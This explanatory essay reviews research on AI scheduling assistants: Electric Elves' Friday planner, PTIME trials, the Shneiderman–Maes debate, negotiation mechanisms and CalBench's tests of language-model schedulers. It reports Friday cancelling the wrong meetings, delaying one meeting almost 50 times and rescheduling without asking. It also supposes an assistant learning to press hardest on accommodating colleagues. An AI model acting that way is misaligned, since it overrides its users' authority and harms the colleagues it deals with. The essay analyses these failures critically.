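Asking is very valuable when the user is in the office. For a large meeting when the user is away, asking adds nothing, and delaying makes things worse. Asking and waiting for ever, as Friday did before it had a time-out, scored −277 in the best of these cases and about −7 trillion for a large meeting with the user in the office. The trillions come from the exponential penalty and shouldn't be taken literally, but waiting for ever would score worst under any penalty that rises steeply enough.

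### How Friday planned ahead

Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action will lead to each new situation, and a reward or cost for each step. The value of a situation s is

V(s) = max [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

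where the maximum is over the actions a. R is the immediate reward, and the sum is the average value of the situations s′ that may follow. In the invented example, asking for the last time is worth 5. Delaying and then asking is therefore worth 3, and asking for the first time is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3, or 6.5 again. A computer repeats this calculation until the values settle, and the result is a policy that gives the best action for every situation.

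Friday's model had about 2,800 situations for each meeting, each combining factors such as the time left, the user's location, and any earlier delays or replies. The rewards included the value of the meeting with and without the user, along with penalties for making people wait, for rescheduling, and for bothering the user with each question. The penalty for a question was higher for a phone message than for a dialog box. Under one policy, Friday would ask the user, wait if there was no reply, and then delay the meeting by 15 minutes on its own if a delay was still needed.

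This design dealt with each of the earlier failures. Friday now asked before cancelling a meeting, because a wrong cancellation carried a high penalty. It could delay a meeting to give an absent user time to reply, and one long delay now scored better than many short ones. The designers also fixed the problem of the 50 delays partly by giving a fourth delay of the same meeting an infinite penalty, which effectively banned it.

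The policies were still quick to reschedule. In most of the cases for which Scerri and colleagues list Friday's strategy, Friday delayed the meeting twice before asking its user. They say the delays gave it time to reduce uncertainty. That may be reasonable if the model's penalties are right, but the designers chose those penalties, and the other participants had to accept their choice.

To see how much the exact penalties mattered, the team varied them one at a time and counted the situations in which Friday asked. It asked most when the penalty for delay was moderate. When the penalty was low, Friday could safely delay without asking, and when it was very high, Friday could safely decide against delaying. Small changes barely affected the policy near the settings in use but changed it greatly at some others, so a team copying the design for another office would need to repeat these checks.

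Friday also asked users less often when they took longer to answer, and it stopped asking altogether when the expected wait was long enough. This follows from the calculation, but it means the busiest users, who may care most about their calendars, could have the least say over them.

### Rules that the user could set

Users wanted some control over these decisions, so the team let them set safety constraints. A user could forbid an action in certain situations, forbid a situation altogether, or require that something happen. Some users prohibited moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask them in certain situations. For example, a user might require this for meetings that start while they are at their desk, because they know they will answer.

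The planning method put these rules first. Friday avoided anything forbidden, then met as many requirements as possible, and only then compared expected values, so it would not break a prohibition it could obey, however large the benefit.

The rules also limited earlier steps in the plan. If a user forbids meetings at noon, Friday can't delay an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes. It must also avoid any earlier step that might leave it with only forbidden options. Scerri and colleagues proved that a policy that passes this check has zero probability of breaking a prohibition.

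The proof applies to the situations in the model, which may not match the real ones. If the GPS receiver is wrong about where the user is, Friday may apply the wrong rule. Users also have to think of a rule before they need it. A rule about lunch is easy to think of, but few people would have thought to forbid a 50th delay.

The team collected ten different constraints from all the users and tested them together. The constraints ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 situations and reduced the average number of actions available in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. Planning was 28% faster because the computer had fewer possibilities to consider. However, the planner still had to make most of the decisions, and no single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints.

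### Seven months of use

Ten people used the repaired system heavily between June and December 2000, usually with five to ten Fridays running at once. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, from fewer than 20 for some users to more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. For most users, Friday made at least half of these changes without asking, and people made the rest by hand.

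The Fridays also ran auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings. Each assistant submitted a bid showing whether its user was willing and capable of speaking. The software chose the speaker in five of the seven auctions, and a person chose in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. One of the speakers the software chose had a bid marked willing but not capable.

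One strategy turned out to be enough for the auctions, because bids arrived in much the same way each time and a delay always did about the same harm. The team replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for the human leader and then decided. On the records of three past auctions, the short program would have closed the bidding with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the planner. Planning was worthwhile for meetings because the user's location and the importance of the meeting kept changing.

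A simulation suggests that such variety is common. The team generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, who differed in how well they decided and how quickly they answered. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved passing control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to leave the decision with the most capable person. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was best to give that person a brief chance to decide before the assistant acted. Longer strategies were useful mainly when the harm from waiting was moderate.

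Scerri and colleagues report that Friday never repeated any of the four serious mistakes after the repair, and that its remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. The group sent very few emails about late meetings because the Fridays passed on the news. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues also count the deployment as a success in *Electric Elves* (2008), though they draw lessons about privacy and office manners as well as autonomy.

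This is good evidence that the new design was safer than the old one in the office the team built it for, but weaker evidence that it was safe. If serious mistakes happened once in every 230 meetings, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 700. The team also ran no controlled comparison of how much time people saved or how well they liked the decisions.

The biggest limitation is that the users were the designers' own research group. Tambe and Pynadath, whose Friday assistants had cancelled the wrong meetings, were two of the three people who wrote up the repair. They could change the software's penalties when it made mistakes, and they had professional reasons to keep using it.

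The model also assumed that users' answers were always right. If a user promised to arrive in 15 minutes, the planner treated that as certain, although people who are running late often miss their new arrival time too. The model treated each decision separately, although a user who receives six questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly.

Even these well-informed users adapted to the software. Some preferred to arrive at meetings a minute or two early, in case their Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting for everyone.

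## Why were users reluctant to hand over their calendars?

Users had good reasons to keep scheduling meetings themselves. The assistants made mistakes, explained little of what they were doing, and often turned a quick job into a slow one. Users also risked losing authority over their time and revealing private information to colleagues, and better predictions wouldn't have removed either risk. The evidence about extra work and missing explanations comes from people who tried the software, while the evidence about authority and privacy comes mostly from studies of ordinary shared calendars and from the designers' reasoning.

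### A week with PTIME

In 2005, Berry and colleagues at SRI expected users to trust PTIME more as it learned their preferences.

That year, fifteen people used PTIME for a week as part of CALO, SRI's larger assistant. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (Berry, Conley and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. Some of its authors were among the fifteen. Several of the users' complaints would have applied even if PTIME had already learned their preferences perfectly.

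PTIME had settings for how much it could do without asking. Users wouldn't change them because nothing explained what changing them would do. This was reasonable. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a setting called "high autonomy" only lets the program accept routine invitations, which is worth 1 to the user, and a 10% chance that it also lets the program cancel meetings, which would make the setting worth −20. Turning it on is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1 on average, so the user should leave it off. Telling the user on screen that the setting doesn't allow cancellations would raise its value to 1, even if the program's judgement didn't improve.

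Users also wanted the program to report its progress and explain any failure. While a program is arranging a meeting with four other people, silence may mean that it is waiting for a reply, has given up or never started. A user who can't tell which may email the others too, duplicating the program's work. Reasons for failure are useful because the user can sometimes remove the cause. For example, if the program can't find a time because it is protecting the user's lunch hour, the user can offer to skip lunch.

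Adding a simple entry also took several steps. Choosing from a list of schedules helps when a meeting is hard to place, but it's a nuisance for someone who has already agreed to have lunch with Kim on Thursday at noon and only needs to write it down.

When PTIME showed a list of candidate schedules, it didn't show the user's calendar beside it. "Tuesday at four" is hard to judge without seeing that Tuesday already has five meetings, or that the three o'clock meeting is across town. PTIME had taken the rest of the week into account, but users couldn't check this at a glance. They had to open the calendar separately or trust a program they had used for a few days.

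Berry and colleagues concluded that an assistant should facilitate scheduling more than automate it. This means helping users see and compare their options, and leaving more of the decisions to them.

Fifteen users are enough to uncover common problems. If a problem affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of the fifteen will run into it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. But fifteen people are too few to measure how common a problem is, and a week is too short to test whether trust grows as the program learns. CAP had needed at least a month to learn its user's habits. Some of the users were also authors, who knew more than most people about how PTIME worked, so it probably looked easier to understand than it was. The trial is therefore good evidence that an assistant should facilitate more than automate in its first week, but much weaker evidence about what it should do after a year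 with the same person.

### Mistakes and explanations

Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton interviewed test users of CALO about trust for *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008). They argued that people would make very limited use of adaptive agents whose actions and results they did not trust, and that researchers had done little to find out what this trust depends on. The interviews produced eight themes, including how transparent the program was, where its information came from, what users had expected of it, and whether they could check what it had done.

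These themes fit the complaints about PTIME. Interviews are a good way to learn what people think would make them trust a program, but they are less good at showing whether people would then delegate more. To find out, researchers would have to give explanations to only some users and compare how many decisions each group handed over.

In the first Electric Elves trial, one user gave the assistant full autonomy and another gave it none, depending on how well it had guessed. Two people can't establish a general rule, but both chose after watching the software work, so their choices are stronger evidence of how people respond to mistakes than a designer's guess about what users fear.

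Explanations can also reduce the amount of checking a user has to do, even if they don't make the assistant more accurate, by showing where it tends to make mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes a hundred decisions, twenty of them about meetings with people from outside the organisation, and its only mistakes are five of those twenty. A user who knows that the assistant is weak on these meetings can check just the twenty. A user who doesn't know this has to check all hundred to catch the same five mistakes, which is five times as much checking, and may reasonably decide that the assistant isn't worth having.

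Explaining a suggestion helps only if the explanation is true. MIT's learning agent could show the past meetings it had based a suggestion on, so a user could see if it had confused a weekly seminar with a thesis defence. A plausible explanation unrelated to the program's actual method might reassure users just as well, but it would lead them to check the wrong decisions.

### Extra work and interruptions

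Machine learning can't fix every fault that puts users off. In *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, Weber and Yorke-Smith describe how they designed a calendar tool that learned from its users. They studied what kinds of help the intended users wanted, how these people scheduled meetings, and how they liked to receive reminders. They redesigned the tool based on the findings.

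One of their lessons is that usability affects whether people adopt a tool and keep using it. Another is that designers shouldn't neglect a problem just because it is simple and may not need artificial intelligence. For example, showing the calendar next to a list of options requires no learning algorithm, so a research team can easily put it off, but the problem affects users every time the list appears.

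In 2018, Yorke-Smith looked back on PTIME and reported that the project's evaluation had focused almost exclusively on the technology. The experiments measured how much learning improved performance in a controlled setting that simulated real use. PTIME's developers later thought that CALO's evaluation had given too little attention to whether the software was useful and usable. They also warned against judging one component by an evaluation of the whole system, or the reverse. If someone stops using PTIME, the cause may be bad suggestions or an awkward screen, and you can't tell which from a record of how often people used the program.

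Interruptions are another burden on the user. In informal interviews, potential users of an intelligent assistant told Julie Weber that whether they kept using it would depend mainly on how annoying it was. In *Context-Sensitive Intelligent Cueing*, Weber then tested how annoying people found different reminders. Twenty participants, aged 18 to 55, looked at pictures of eight reminder styles and rated each from 0 to 10 for how much it would disrupt what they were doing.

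The eight reminder styles form 28 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 1.4 apparent differences by chance even if all the styles were equally annoying. Weber therefore used a correction that requires stronger evidence for each pair. With this correction, the styles fell into two groups. The more annoying ones were three dialog boxes, two in the centre of the screen and one in an upper corner. The less annoying ones were messages in a sidebar, newly opened message windows and a text message on a mobile phone. Two of the less annoying reminders used red for emphasis, so form seems to have mattered more than colour.

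A second study put the same reminders into eight imagined situations. In one, the user is sorting old emails when a reminder arrives about a meeting with the company's director in five minutes. In another, the user is talking to their boss when a reminder appears for a meeting next week that they never meant to attend. People accepted reminders more readily in the first situation, but their tastes varied so widely that Weber found no way to predict which style a given person would want in a given situation.

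Weber hoped that a program could learn these tastes from a small amount of feedback. But eight styles in eight situations make 64 combinations, and collecting five ratings of each would take about five months if the user saw three reminders every working day. The program could learn faster by assuming that people feel much the same way about similar situations, but Weber's results suggest that this assumption will sometimes be wrong. Participants were also judging pictures and descriptions, so their ratings measure how annoying they expected the reminders to be. A dialog box may become more or less irritating with use.

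### What colleagues learn from a calendar

Some people resisted shared calendars long before the software could learn. Jonathan Grudin's *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988) examines software designed for groups, including automatic meeting schedulers. These search everyone's calendar for a meeting time, which benefits the person who calls the meeting. But the search works only if everyone else keeps an electronic calendar up to date, including people who would otherwise not use one.

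An invented example shows why a group may abandon software that saves it time overall. A manager and seven staff adopt automatic scheduling. Each week, the manager saves an hour and each staff member spends an extra five minutes keeping a calendar. The group gains 25 minutes, but seven of its eight members are worse off. If they let their calendars lapse, the software will propose times when people are busy, and the manager will lose most of the benefit.

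Staff with this kind of reluctance may believe the software works perfectly and still see no reason to do unpaid clerical work for it. An assistant that learned each person's preferences could help by giving all eight people something in return, such as protection from meetings at bad times. Learning only the manager's preferences would make the reluctance worse.

People also use their calendars to manage their dealings with others. Leysia Palen's *Social, Individual and Technological Issues for Groupware Calendar Systems* (1999) examines how people in an organisation used calendars that their colleagues could open. People blocked out time to keep others from booking it, and some wrote entries that meant little to anyone else. An entry such as "busy" on Thursday afternoon may mean a medical appointment, a job interview or quiet time to finish a report. Because the entry is vague, its owner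 can refuse a meeting without giving a reason.

Software that tries to interpret such entries can remove that protection. *Augmenting Shared Personal Calendars* describes Augur, a system meant to let people keep their own calendar habits, including inaccurate entries and private names for events. Augur made up for these by interpreting the text, detecting events that several people shared, and predicting who would attend. This could help colleagues locate someone. But a prediction that someone will probably skip the Monday meeting could embarrass that person, who had left it in the calendar to be polite.

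A scheduling assistant that reads the same entries can misinterpret them as well as reveal them. If it treats a vague block of time as a weak commitment, it may offer the slot to someone else. The user would then have to give the software details they had chosen to keep from their colleagues.

These studies show people protecting their time and privacy from other people, but they don't establish that people refused a learning assistant for the same reasons. Berry, Conley and colleagues listed respect for the user's authority and privacy among the things a deployed assistant needed, but this was a design requirement, not a finding that users had objected. The evidence about authority is slightly more direct, because some Electric Elves users set rules for what their assistants could do alone. These users were willing to delegate but kept particular decisions for themselves.

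Designers may have known too little about how people schedule. In *Rhythm of Work*, Sun, Mok and colleagues (2023) still saw gaps in what researchers understood about workers' scheduling preferences and practices. They set out to fill them with interviews, a survey and a large study of calendars in a multinational organisation.

### The 1997 debate

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. He wanted every action on the screen to have an immediate, visible and reversible result. Pattie Maes, who had helped build MIT's calendar agent, argued for delegating tasks to software. They debated twice in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

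Shneiderman argued that people should understand what is on the screen, feel in control, and be able to predict what the system will do, because then they would take responsibility for their decisions. A press release from CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, also claimed that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

One of Shneiderman's examples was a display of about 4,700 young offenders' cases. It plotted each person's age against the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan, which was supposed to take no more than 25. Many cases were far over the limit. The display also showed some unexpected lines, which Shneiderman's team first took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed that they represented young people arrested in the same county on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to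 anticipate all the patterns a person would notice in a tenth of a second.

In 1996, Ben Shneiderman gave designers the general advice to start with an overview, let people zoom in and filter out what they don't want, and supply details when they ask. Eight years later, PTIME's list of schedules did almost the opposite. It gave users the details of several possible weeks without showing them their own week.

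Maes replied that people would have to delegate because they had too much to keep track of. The World Wide Web was too large and disordered to display in full, it changed all the time, and many of its new users had little training. A better interface would not solve this, because there are some tasks people don't want to do at all. Maes said she wouldn't repair her own car even if its engine had a perfect interface. She didn't mind leaving the details to a mechanic if the repair was reasonably good and saved her time.

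Her group's Kasbah system shows how a user might limit what an agent can do. A person selling a used CD could tell an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and lower the price only near the end. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. The seller gave up control of the bargaining but could not end up with less than $9. Meetings are harder to delegate this way because no single number can prevent nearly everything that could go wrong in a week of appointments, as a minimum price can in the sale of a CD.

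Maes also limited her claim to problems where errors do little harm, such as recommending a web page the user doesn't want. She said this when an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, and she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. A wrong suggestion in a private calendar is that kind of error, but three years later one of the Electric Elves assistants made a more serious one when it cancelled a meeting with the division director.

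Shneiderman said that operators of cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automatic systems when they are unsure what the systems will do, even if the systems might have helped. PTIME's users did something similar, with far less at stake, when they left its autonomy settings alone. Predictability can therefore affect how much people delegate, as well as how well they work by hand.

An accident at the second debate illustrated the point. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred. He did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving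 too little feedback. The camera had worked as designed. Better focusing technology would not necessarily have saved the pictures, because the camera would still have needed information about what Wexelblat wanted to photograph.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes said that agents could succeed only if users understood them and could hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control. She called agents a complement to well-designed screens and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point, accepting adaptive methods "below the table", like those that adjust a car's engine, as long as the part the user deals with stays predictable.

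Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed about what people want. Shneiderman thought users want to feel they did the job themselves, while Maes thought they sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and have a film recommended to them. Neither offered much evidence, and Shneiderman urged researchers to stop arguing over whose system was friendlier and report on real users doing real tasks.

Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because he worked with well-organised data and trained users, while she worked with changing, disordered information and ordinary users. Calendar work has some of both. One person's week is well organised and fits on a screen, so choosing a slot by looking is easy. Arranging the meeting, however, may mean chasing five people for replies over several days, and few users would feel a sense of accomplishment from that. A user could sensibly want to choose the time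 personally and delegate the chasing, which is close to the kind of help Berry, Conley and colleagues recommended after their trial.

### Would better software have won users over?

Much of the reluctance was a reasonable response to weak software, whose unexplained settings, missing progress reports and needless steps are faults that designers can fix. People can hand over their calendars, as managers have long done with secretaries. A secretary can explain why a meeting moved, be told never to do it again, and keep a job interview confidential. The early assistants could do little of this, so users' caution towards them is weak evidence of how they would treat software that could.

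Greater accuracy should make users less reluctant to hand over their calendars, but they should still be reluctant about some decisions. If an assistant makes twenty scheduling decisions a week and each takes ten seconds to check, checking them all takes a little under three hours a year. If one decision in ten is wrong, the user catches about 104 mistakes, or one for every 100 seconds of checking, which is worthwhile for most meetings. If one in a thousand is wrong, the user catches about one mistake in the same three hours. That is too much time to protect a routine coffee, but perhaps not an appointment that took two months to get.

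Users of the more accurate assistant would do best to check only the few decisions where a mistake would be serious. The assistant would have to show them which decisions those are and what it plans to do, so users would still need explanations after most of the errors had gone.

Better predictions also don't settle who is responsible for a mistake. Maes accepted that people should take responsibility for their agents, because the software runs on their behalf and they chose to delegate to it. If so, the user has to apologise to the director when the assistant cancels the wrong meeting, and has good reason to want the final say on that meeting even if the assistant is rarely wrong.

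## What changes when an assistant deals with other people?

An assistant that arranges meetings with other people has to decide how hard to push for its user and how much of the user's calendar to reveal. Several assistants can each follow its user's wishes and still settle on a time that suits hardly anyone. Finding the best time for the group is fairly easy if everyone honestly reports how much each slot suits them, but much harder if people keep that information private or have a reason to distort it.

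Many scheduling preferences also depend on who else is involved. A user who dislikes eight o'clock meetings may accept one from the division director and refuse one from a supplier. If a colleague rearranged his Thursday last week to fit the user in, it is probably the user's turn to give way. Oh and Smith's learner took rank into account, but only to discount the user's compromises and infer what the user would have preferred. An assistant that negotiates must also account for those compromises, including whom the user gives way to and who has already given way to the user, but calendars seldom record this.

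### Three obedient assistants and a bad time

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cai are all free at three times, which they would rate from 0 to 10 as follows.

| | Monday 9:00 | Tuesday 11:00 | Wednesday 4:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Cai | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 15 |

Ana calls the meeting, and her assistant proposes her favorite time, Monday. Ben and Cai have told their assistants to accept any free time, so both accept. Each assistant has done what its user asked, but Tuesday would have been much better for Ben and Cai and only slightly worse for Ana.

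The assistants would have done no better if each had insisted on its user's favorite. They would have proposed Monday, Wednesday and Tuesday, and failed to agree on a meeting.

Yes-or-no answers can't show that Tuesday is the best choice, because everyone can make all three times. The assistants have to exchange some information about how well each time suits their users. Adding up the scores also assumes that Ana's 10 means about the same as Ben's and that nobody exaggerates.

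### Finding a free time

*Adaptive surrogate agents* (Sen and Durfee, 1994) studies the simpler problem of finding a time when everyone is free. The host's assistant proposes one or more times, and each invitee's assistant can answer yes or no, or suggest alternatives. They repeat this until they find a common time or run out of options. The assistants can hold proposed times while they negotiate, which prevents double-booking but keeps other meetings out of those hours.

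Sen and Durfee calculated how many rounds different strategies would need. In one case, one invitee has three of the four possible openings in each part of the calendar, and the other has two. A proposed time has a 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5%, chance of suiting both. Proposing one time per round, starting with the earliest, takes 2.6 rounds on average, and proposing three takes 1.3. A third strategy first asks how many openings each invitee has in each part of the calendar, then starts with the most promising part. It takes 3.6 rounds because every part is equally busy, so the round spent asking is wasted.

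In another case, the host is free early on, when one invitee is nearly fully booked. Proposing one time per round takes 10.7 rounds, proposing three takes 3.8, and asking about openings first takes 2.2. No strategy was fastest in every case, so Sen and Durfee wanted assistants to choose a strategy for each meeting. The faster strategies generally revealed more of someone's calendar.

These calculations assume that the assistants cooperate and that any free time is acceptable. By that standard, Ana's Monday meeting is a complete success because everyone agrees in the first round. Sen and Durfee left users' preferences for later work.

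### Making honesty pay

Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994), in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, have users express their preferences by assigning "convenience points" to the possible times. The system picks the time with the highest total. In the example, Tuesday wins if everyone scores honestly, but Ana can get Monday by claiming that Tuesday is worth nothing to her, which cuts Tuesday's total to 14.

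To discourage this, Ephrati and colleagues used the Clarke tax, a charge that economists had devised for group decisions. Each user pays for the loss that their declaration causes everyone else:

tax = (others' points for the time they would get without this user) − (others' points for the time chosen).

Without Ana, Ben and Cai would meet on Tuesday, which is worth 14 points to them. Her false report moves the meeting to Monday, which is worth 7. She therefore pays the 7-point difference for a time she values only 1 point more than Tuesday. If she tells the truth, she pays nothing, because Tuesday wins with or without her.

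Honest users sometimes lose points too. In the paper's example, two of three people prefer midday to evening and get it, losing 3 points and 1 point respectively. The third, who wanted the evening, keeps all 5 points for later meetings. The balance of points is therefore a rough record of who has given way.

The scheme needs a closed system that everyone joins and that controls the supply of points. It also needs access to every calendar, since Ana could otherwise block out Tuesday instead of giving it a low score. Ephrati and colleagues described a more private version, but in that version honesty is a user's best policy only if the others are honest too. They also chose to maximise total convenience, so they would rather give two people 0 and 11 points of convenience than 5 each.

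Their proof that users do best by reporting their preferences honestly considers one scheduling decision at a time. Crawford and Veloso (2004), in *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, say that the scheme does not guarantee honesty. Carrying points over from one decision to the next could give users a reason to misreport. One user in the paper's example spent 3 points on a time worth 4. If an important meeting next week makes each point worth twice as much, those 3 points are worth 6, and the user would have done better to understate the preference and save them.

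One person may also give up more than another in a joint solution. Grubshtein and Meisels, in *Cost of cooperation for scheduling meetings*, proposed a way to measure this for each participant. If the assistants would otherwise have chosen Monday, Ana loses 1 point by agreeing to Tuesday, while Ben gains 3 and Cai gains 4. An assistant that serves only Ana has no reason to agree unless she expects something in return or cares about her colleagues.

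### Whose meeting should move?

When the participants have no free time in common, somebody has to move a meeting. *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem* (Modi and Veloso, 2005) compared four rules for when an assistant should accept a proposed time that clashes with an existing meeting. The assistant could always accept, never accept, accept if the existing meeting had fewer participants than the new one, or accept if the existing meeting would be easier to reschedule.

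To judge how easy a meeting would be to reschedule, the last rule estimates the chance that everyone involved is free at a given time. If one participant's calendar is 90% full and the other's is 40% full, that chance is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%.

Modi and Veloso tested the rules in a simulated organisation of 32 people at four levels. Calendars were 90% full at the top level and 30% full at the bottom. They ran the simulation 500 times for each rule. In each run, the assistants tried to add a four-person meeting and find new times for any meetings it displaced.

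| When to move an existing meeting | Failed runs | Average messages |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 77% | 2,843 |
| Never | about half | 80 |
| If it has fewer participants | 28% | 38 |
| If it is easier to reschedule | 2% | 49 |

Under the first rule, one new meeting could displace three others, each of which could displace more. In over 350 of the 500 runs, the assistants moved more than 16 meetings. As with the Electric Elves meeting that one assistant delayed almost 50 times, each step followed the rule, but the combined result was absurd. Counting participants stops these chains because a meeting can only displace smaller ones. If every meeting has at least two people, a new four-person meeting can move at most nine others (3 + 3 × 2).

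The 2% failure rate is impressive, but the assistants needed to know how full other people's calendars were. The rule also didn't account for what users wanted or whose meeting had moved last time. It protected people with full calendars, who in this organisation were senior staff, so junior staff probably bore most of the disruption. Modi and Veloso's count of moved meetings didn't distinguish whose they were. In a real office, a junior employee whose meetings keep moving might reasonably want an assistant that eventually refuses to move them.

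### Learning how other assistants negotiate

Crawford and Veloso simulated 20 assistants that offered all their free times at once, much as people do when they share Outlook calendars. This worked well when everyone had a free time in common. The number of messages needed to add 20 meetings stayed roughly the same with up to about 100 meetings already in the calendars. At 120, it rose sharply, because the assistants had to move existing meetings to fit in one that all 20 people would attend.

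Even when scheduling was easy, completely open assistants listed every time an invitee was free without indicating which times the invitee preferred, so only the host's preference counted. Crawford and Veloso suggested that assistants could learn to recognise easy cases and offer their users' preferred times first. In the example, Ben's assistant would offer Wednesday before disclosing that Monday was possible.

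In a later paper, Crawford and Veloso had assistants learn which negotiating strategy worked best with each other assistant. They adapted "experts" algorithms, which treat each strategy as an adviser and rely more on those that have worked well. For instance, if Ben's assistant usually gives way after two refusals, Ana's can learn to refuse twice. The method was effective in their experiments.

An assistant might not negotiate with a real colleague's assistant often enough to learn which strategy works best. If two people arrange one meeting a month, their assistants negotiate 12 times a year, which is enough to try each of four strategies three times. An assistant that learns only from its own user's satisfaction may also learn to press hardest on the most accommodating colleagues, who are often people the user already owes a favor.

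### What privacy costs the group

Assistants can find a better joint schedule if they reveal more about how inconvenient each time would be for their users, but they don't have to reveal everything. If Ana, Ben and Cai's assistants described each time only as good, acceptable or bad, Tuesday would be the only one that none of them called bad. Secrecy can also have practical advantages. *Multi-agent meeting scheduling*, an early simulation study, reports that scheduling performance was more stable when agents tried to keep calendars and preferences private, though stable performance isn't necessarily good.

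*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in language models. Each of its 90 tasks has five assistants, each of which can see only its own user's 16-slot calendar. Five meetings arrive one after another, each for three of the five users. The assistants exchange messages, then separately enter the meeting in their calendars. The meeting counts as booked only if all three choose the same slot and any earlier meetings they have moved still match in everyone's calendar.

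Most slots already contain errands, some of which can't move. Moving any other errand adds a penalty of 1 in half of the tasks, and a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 in the other half. A program with access to all the calendars finds the schedule with the lowest possible penalty, and the assistants' extra penalty is whatever they incur beyond that. Zou and colleagues also measured how unevenly the extra penalty fell across the assistants. If one of five assistants has an extra penalty of 3 and the others have none, the average is 0.6, and the assistants differ from it by 0.96 on average.

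The table gives results for the tasks with varied costs. The last four rows are older scheduling methods that don't use language models.

| | Meetings booked | Extra cost | Unevenness | Messages per participant per booked meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 3.8 |
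| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 3.4 |
| IMAP | 100% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| DSM, open setting | 99% | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.8 |
| DSM, private setting | 49% | 2.08 | 1.87 | 4.4 |
| SD-MAP | 63% | 3.64 | 1.38 | 7.3 |

When costs were equal, the models booked between 77% and 93% of meetings. Across the whole test, the assistants booked all their own meetings in 358 of 630 cases (57%), but in about a quarter of those cases they caused avoidable disruption.

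Sending more messages didn't reliably lower the cost. GPT-5.4 Mini sent about as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had four times the extra cost, so the content of the messages seems to have mattered more. GPT-5.4 Mini reported its availability at least as often as the other models, but mentioned its own costs or constraints only 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the others. This protected its users' privacy but gave the other assistants little help in sharing the burden fairly. For example, if Ben's assistant never mentions that Monday is difficult for him, the others have no reason to avoid that day.

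Silence can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and had the lowest and most even extra costs of all the models. Its low average may be misleading, since an unbooked meeting adds no extra cost. Among assistants that booked all their meetings, Llama's had the second-highest extra cost.

Zou and colleagues told every assistant not to share its costs and to describe difficulty only in general terms. GPT-5.4 Mini may simply have followed these instructions more strictly than the others. A user who tells an assistant to keep the calendar confidential could therefore take on more than a fair share of the inconvenience.

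To measure privacy loss, Zou and colleagues asked each model after every round how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed, and counted only changes towards the truth. A separate model that read the messages found about 70% more leakage, so the original figures are probably too low. The first assistant to speak about a meeting gave away the equivalent of 4.7 slots, compared with 3.8 for the others, with no detectable saving in cost.

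In the main test, no assistant revealed the private description of an event. In an earlier set of 504 games, some of which included an assistant that probed for information, 35 of 36,858 messages revealed one. Assistants passed on details of someone else's costs or errands far more often, 1,757 times. For users who worry about what colleagues can learn from their calendars, these disclosures may matter more than the rare mention of a medical appointment.

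### Why did a simple sum do so well?

IMAP is the calculation from the Ana, Ben and Cai example. Each participant's software sends the cost of every slot to the software organising the meeting, which picks the slot with the lowest total. IMAP booked every meeting with an average of two messages per participant, fewer than any of the language models sent. In the varied tasks, only Llama had a lower extra cost, but it left 23% of its meetings unbooked.

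The language models did poorly, but the comparison isn't quite fair. IMAP could send exact costs, which the models had instructions not to reveal. IMAP also depends on honest reports, which CalBench assumes throughout. Without a Clarke tax or similar charge, Ana's software could report a falsely high cost for Tuesday and get Monday.

DSM gives clearer evidence of the drawbacks of privacy, because Zou and colleagues ran much the same method with open and private settings. The organiser offers several slots and the others score them. Under the open settings, the organiser could offer up to 12 slots at a time and kept trying until a slot worked. Under the private settings, the organiser could offer no more than two at a time and stopped sooner. Moving from open to private settings cut the booking rate from 99% to 49% and more than quadrupled the extra cost.

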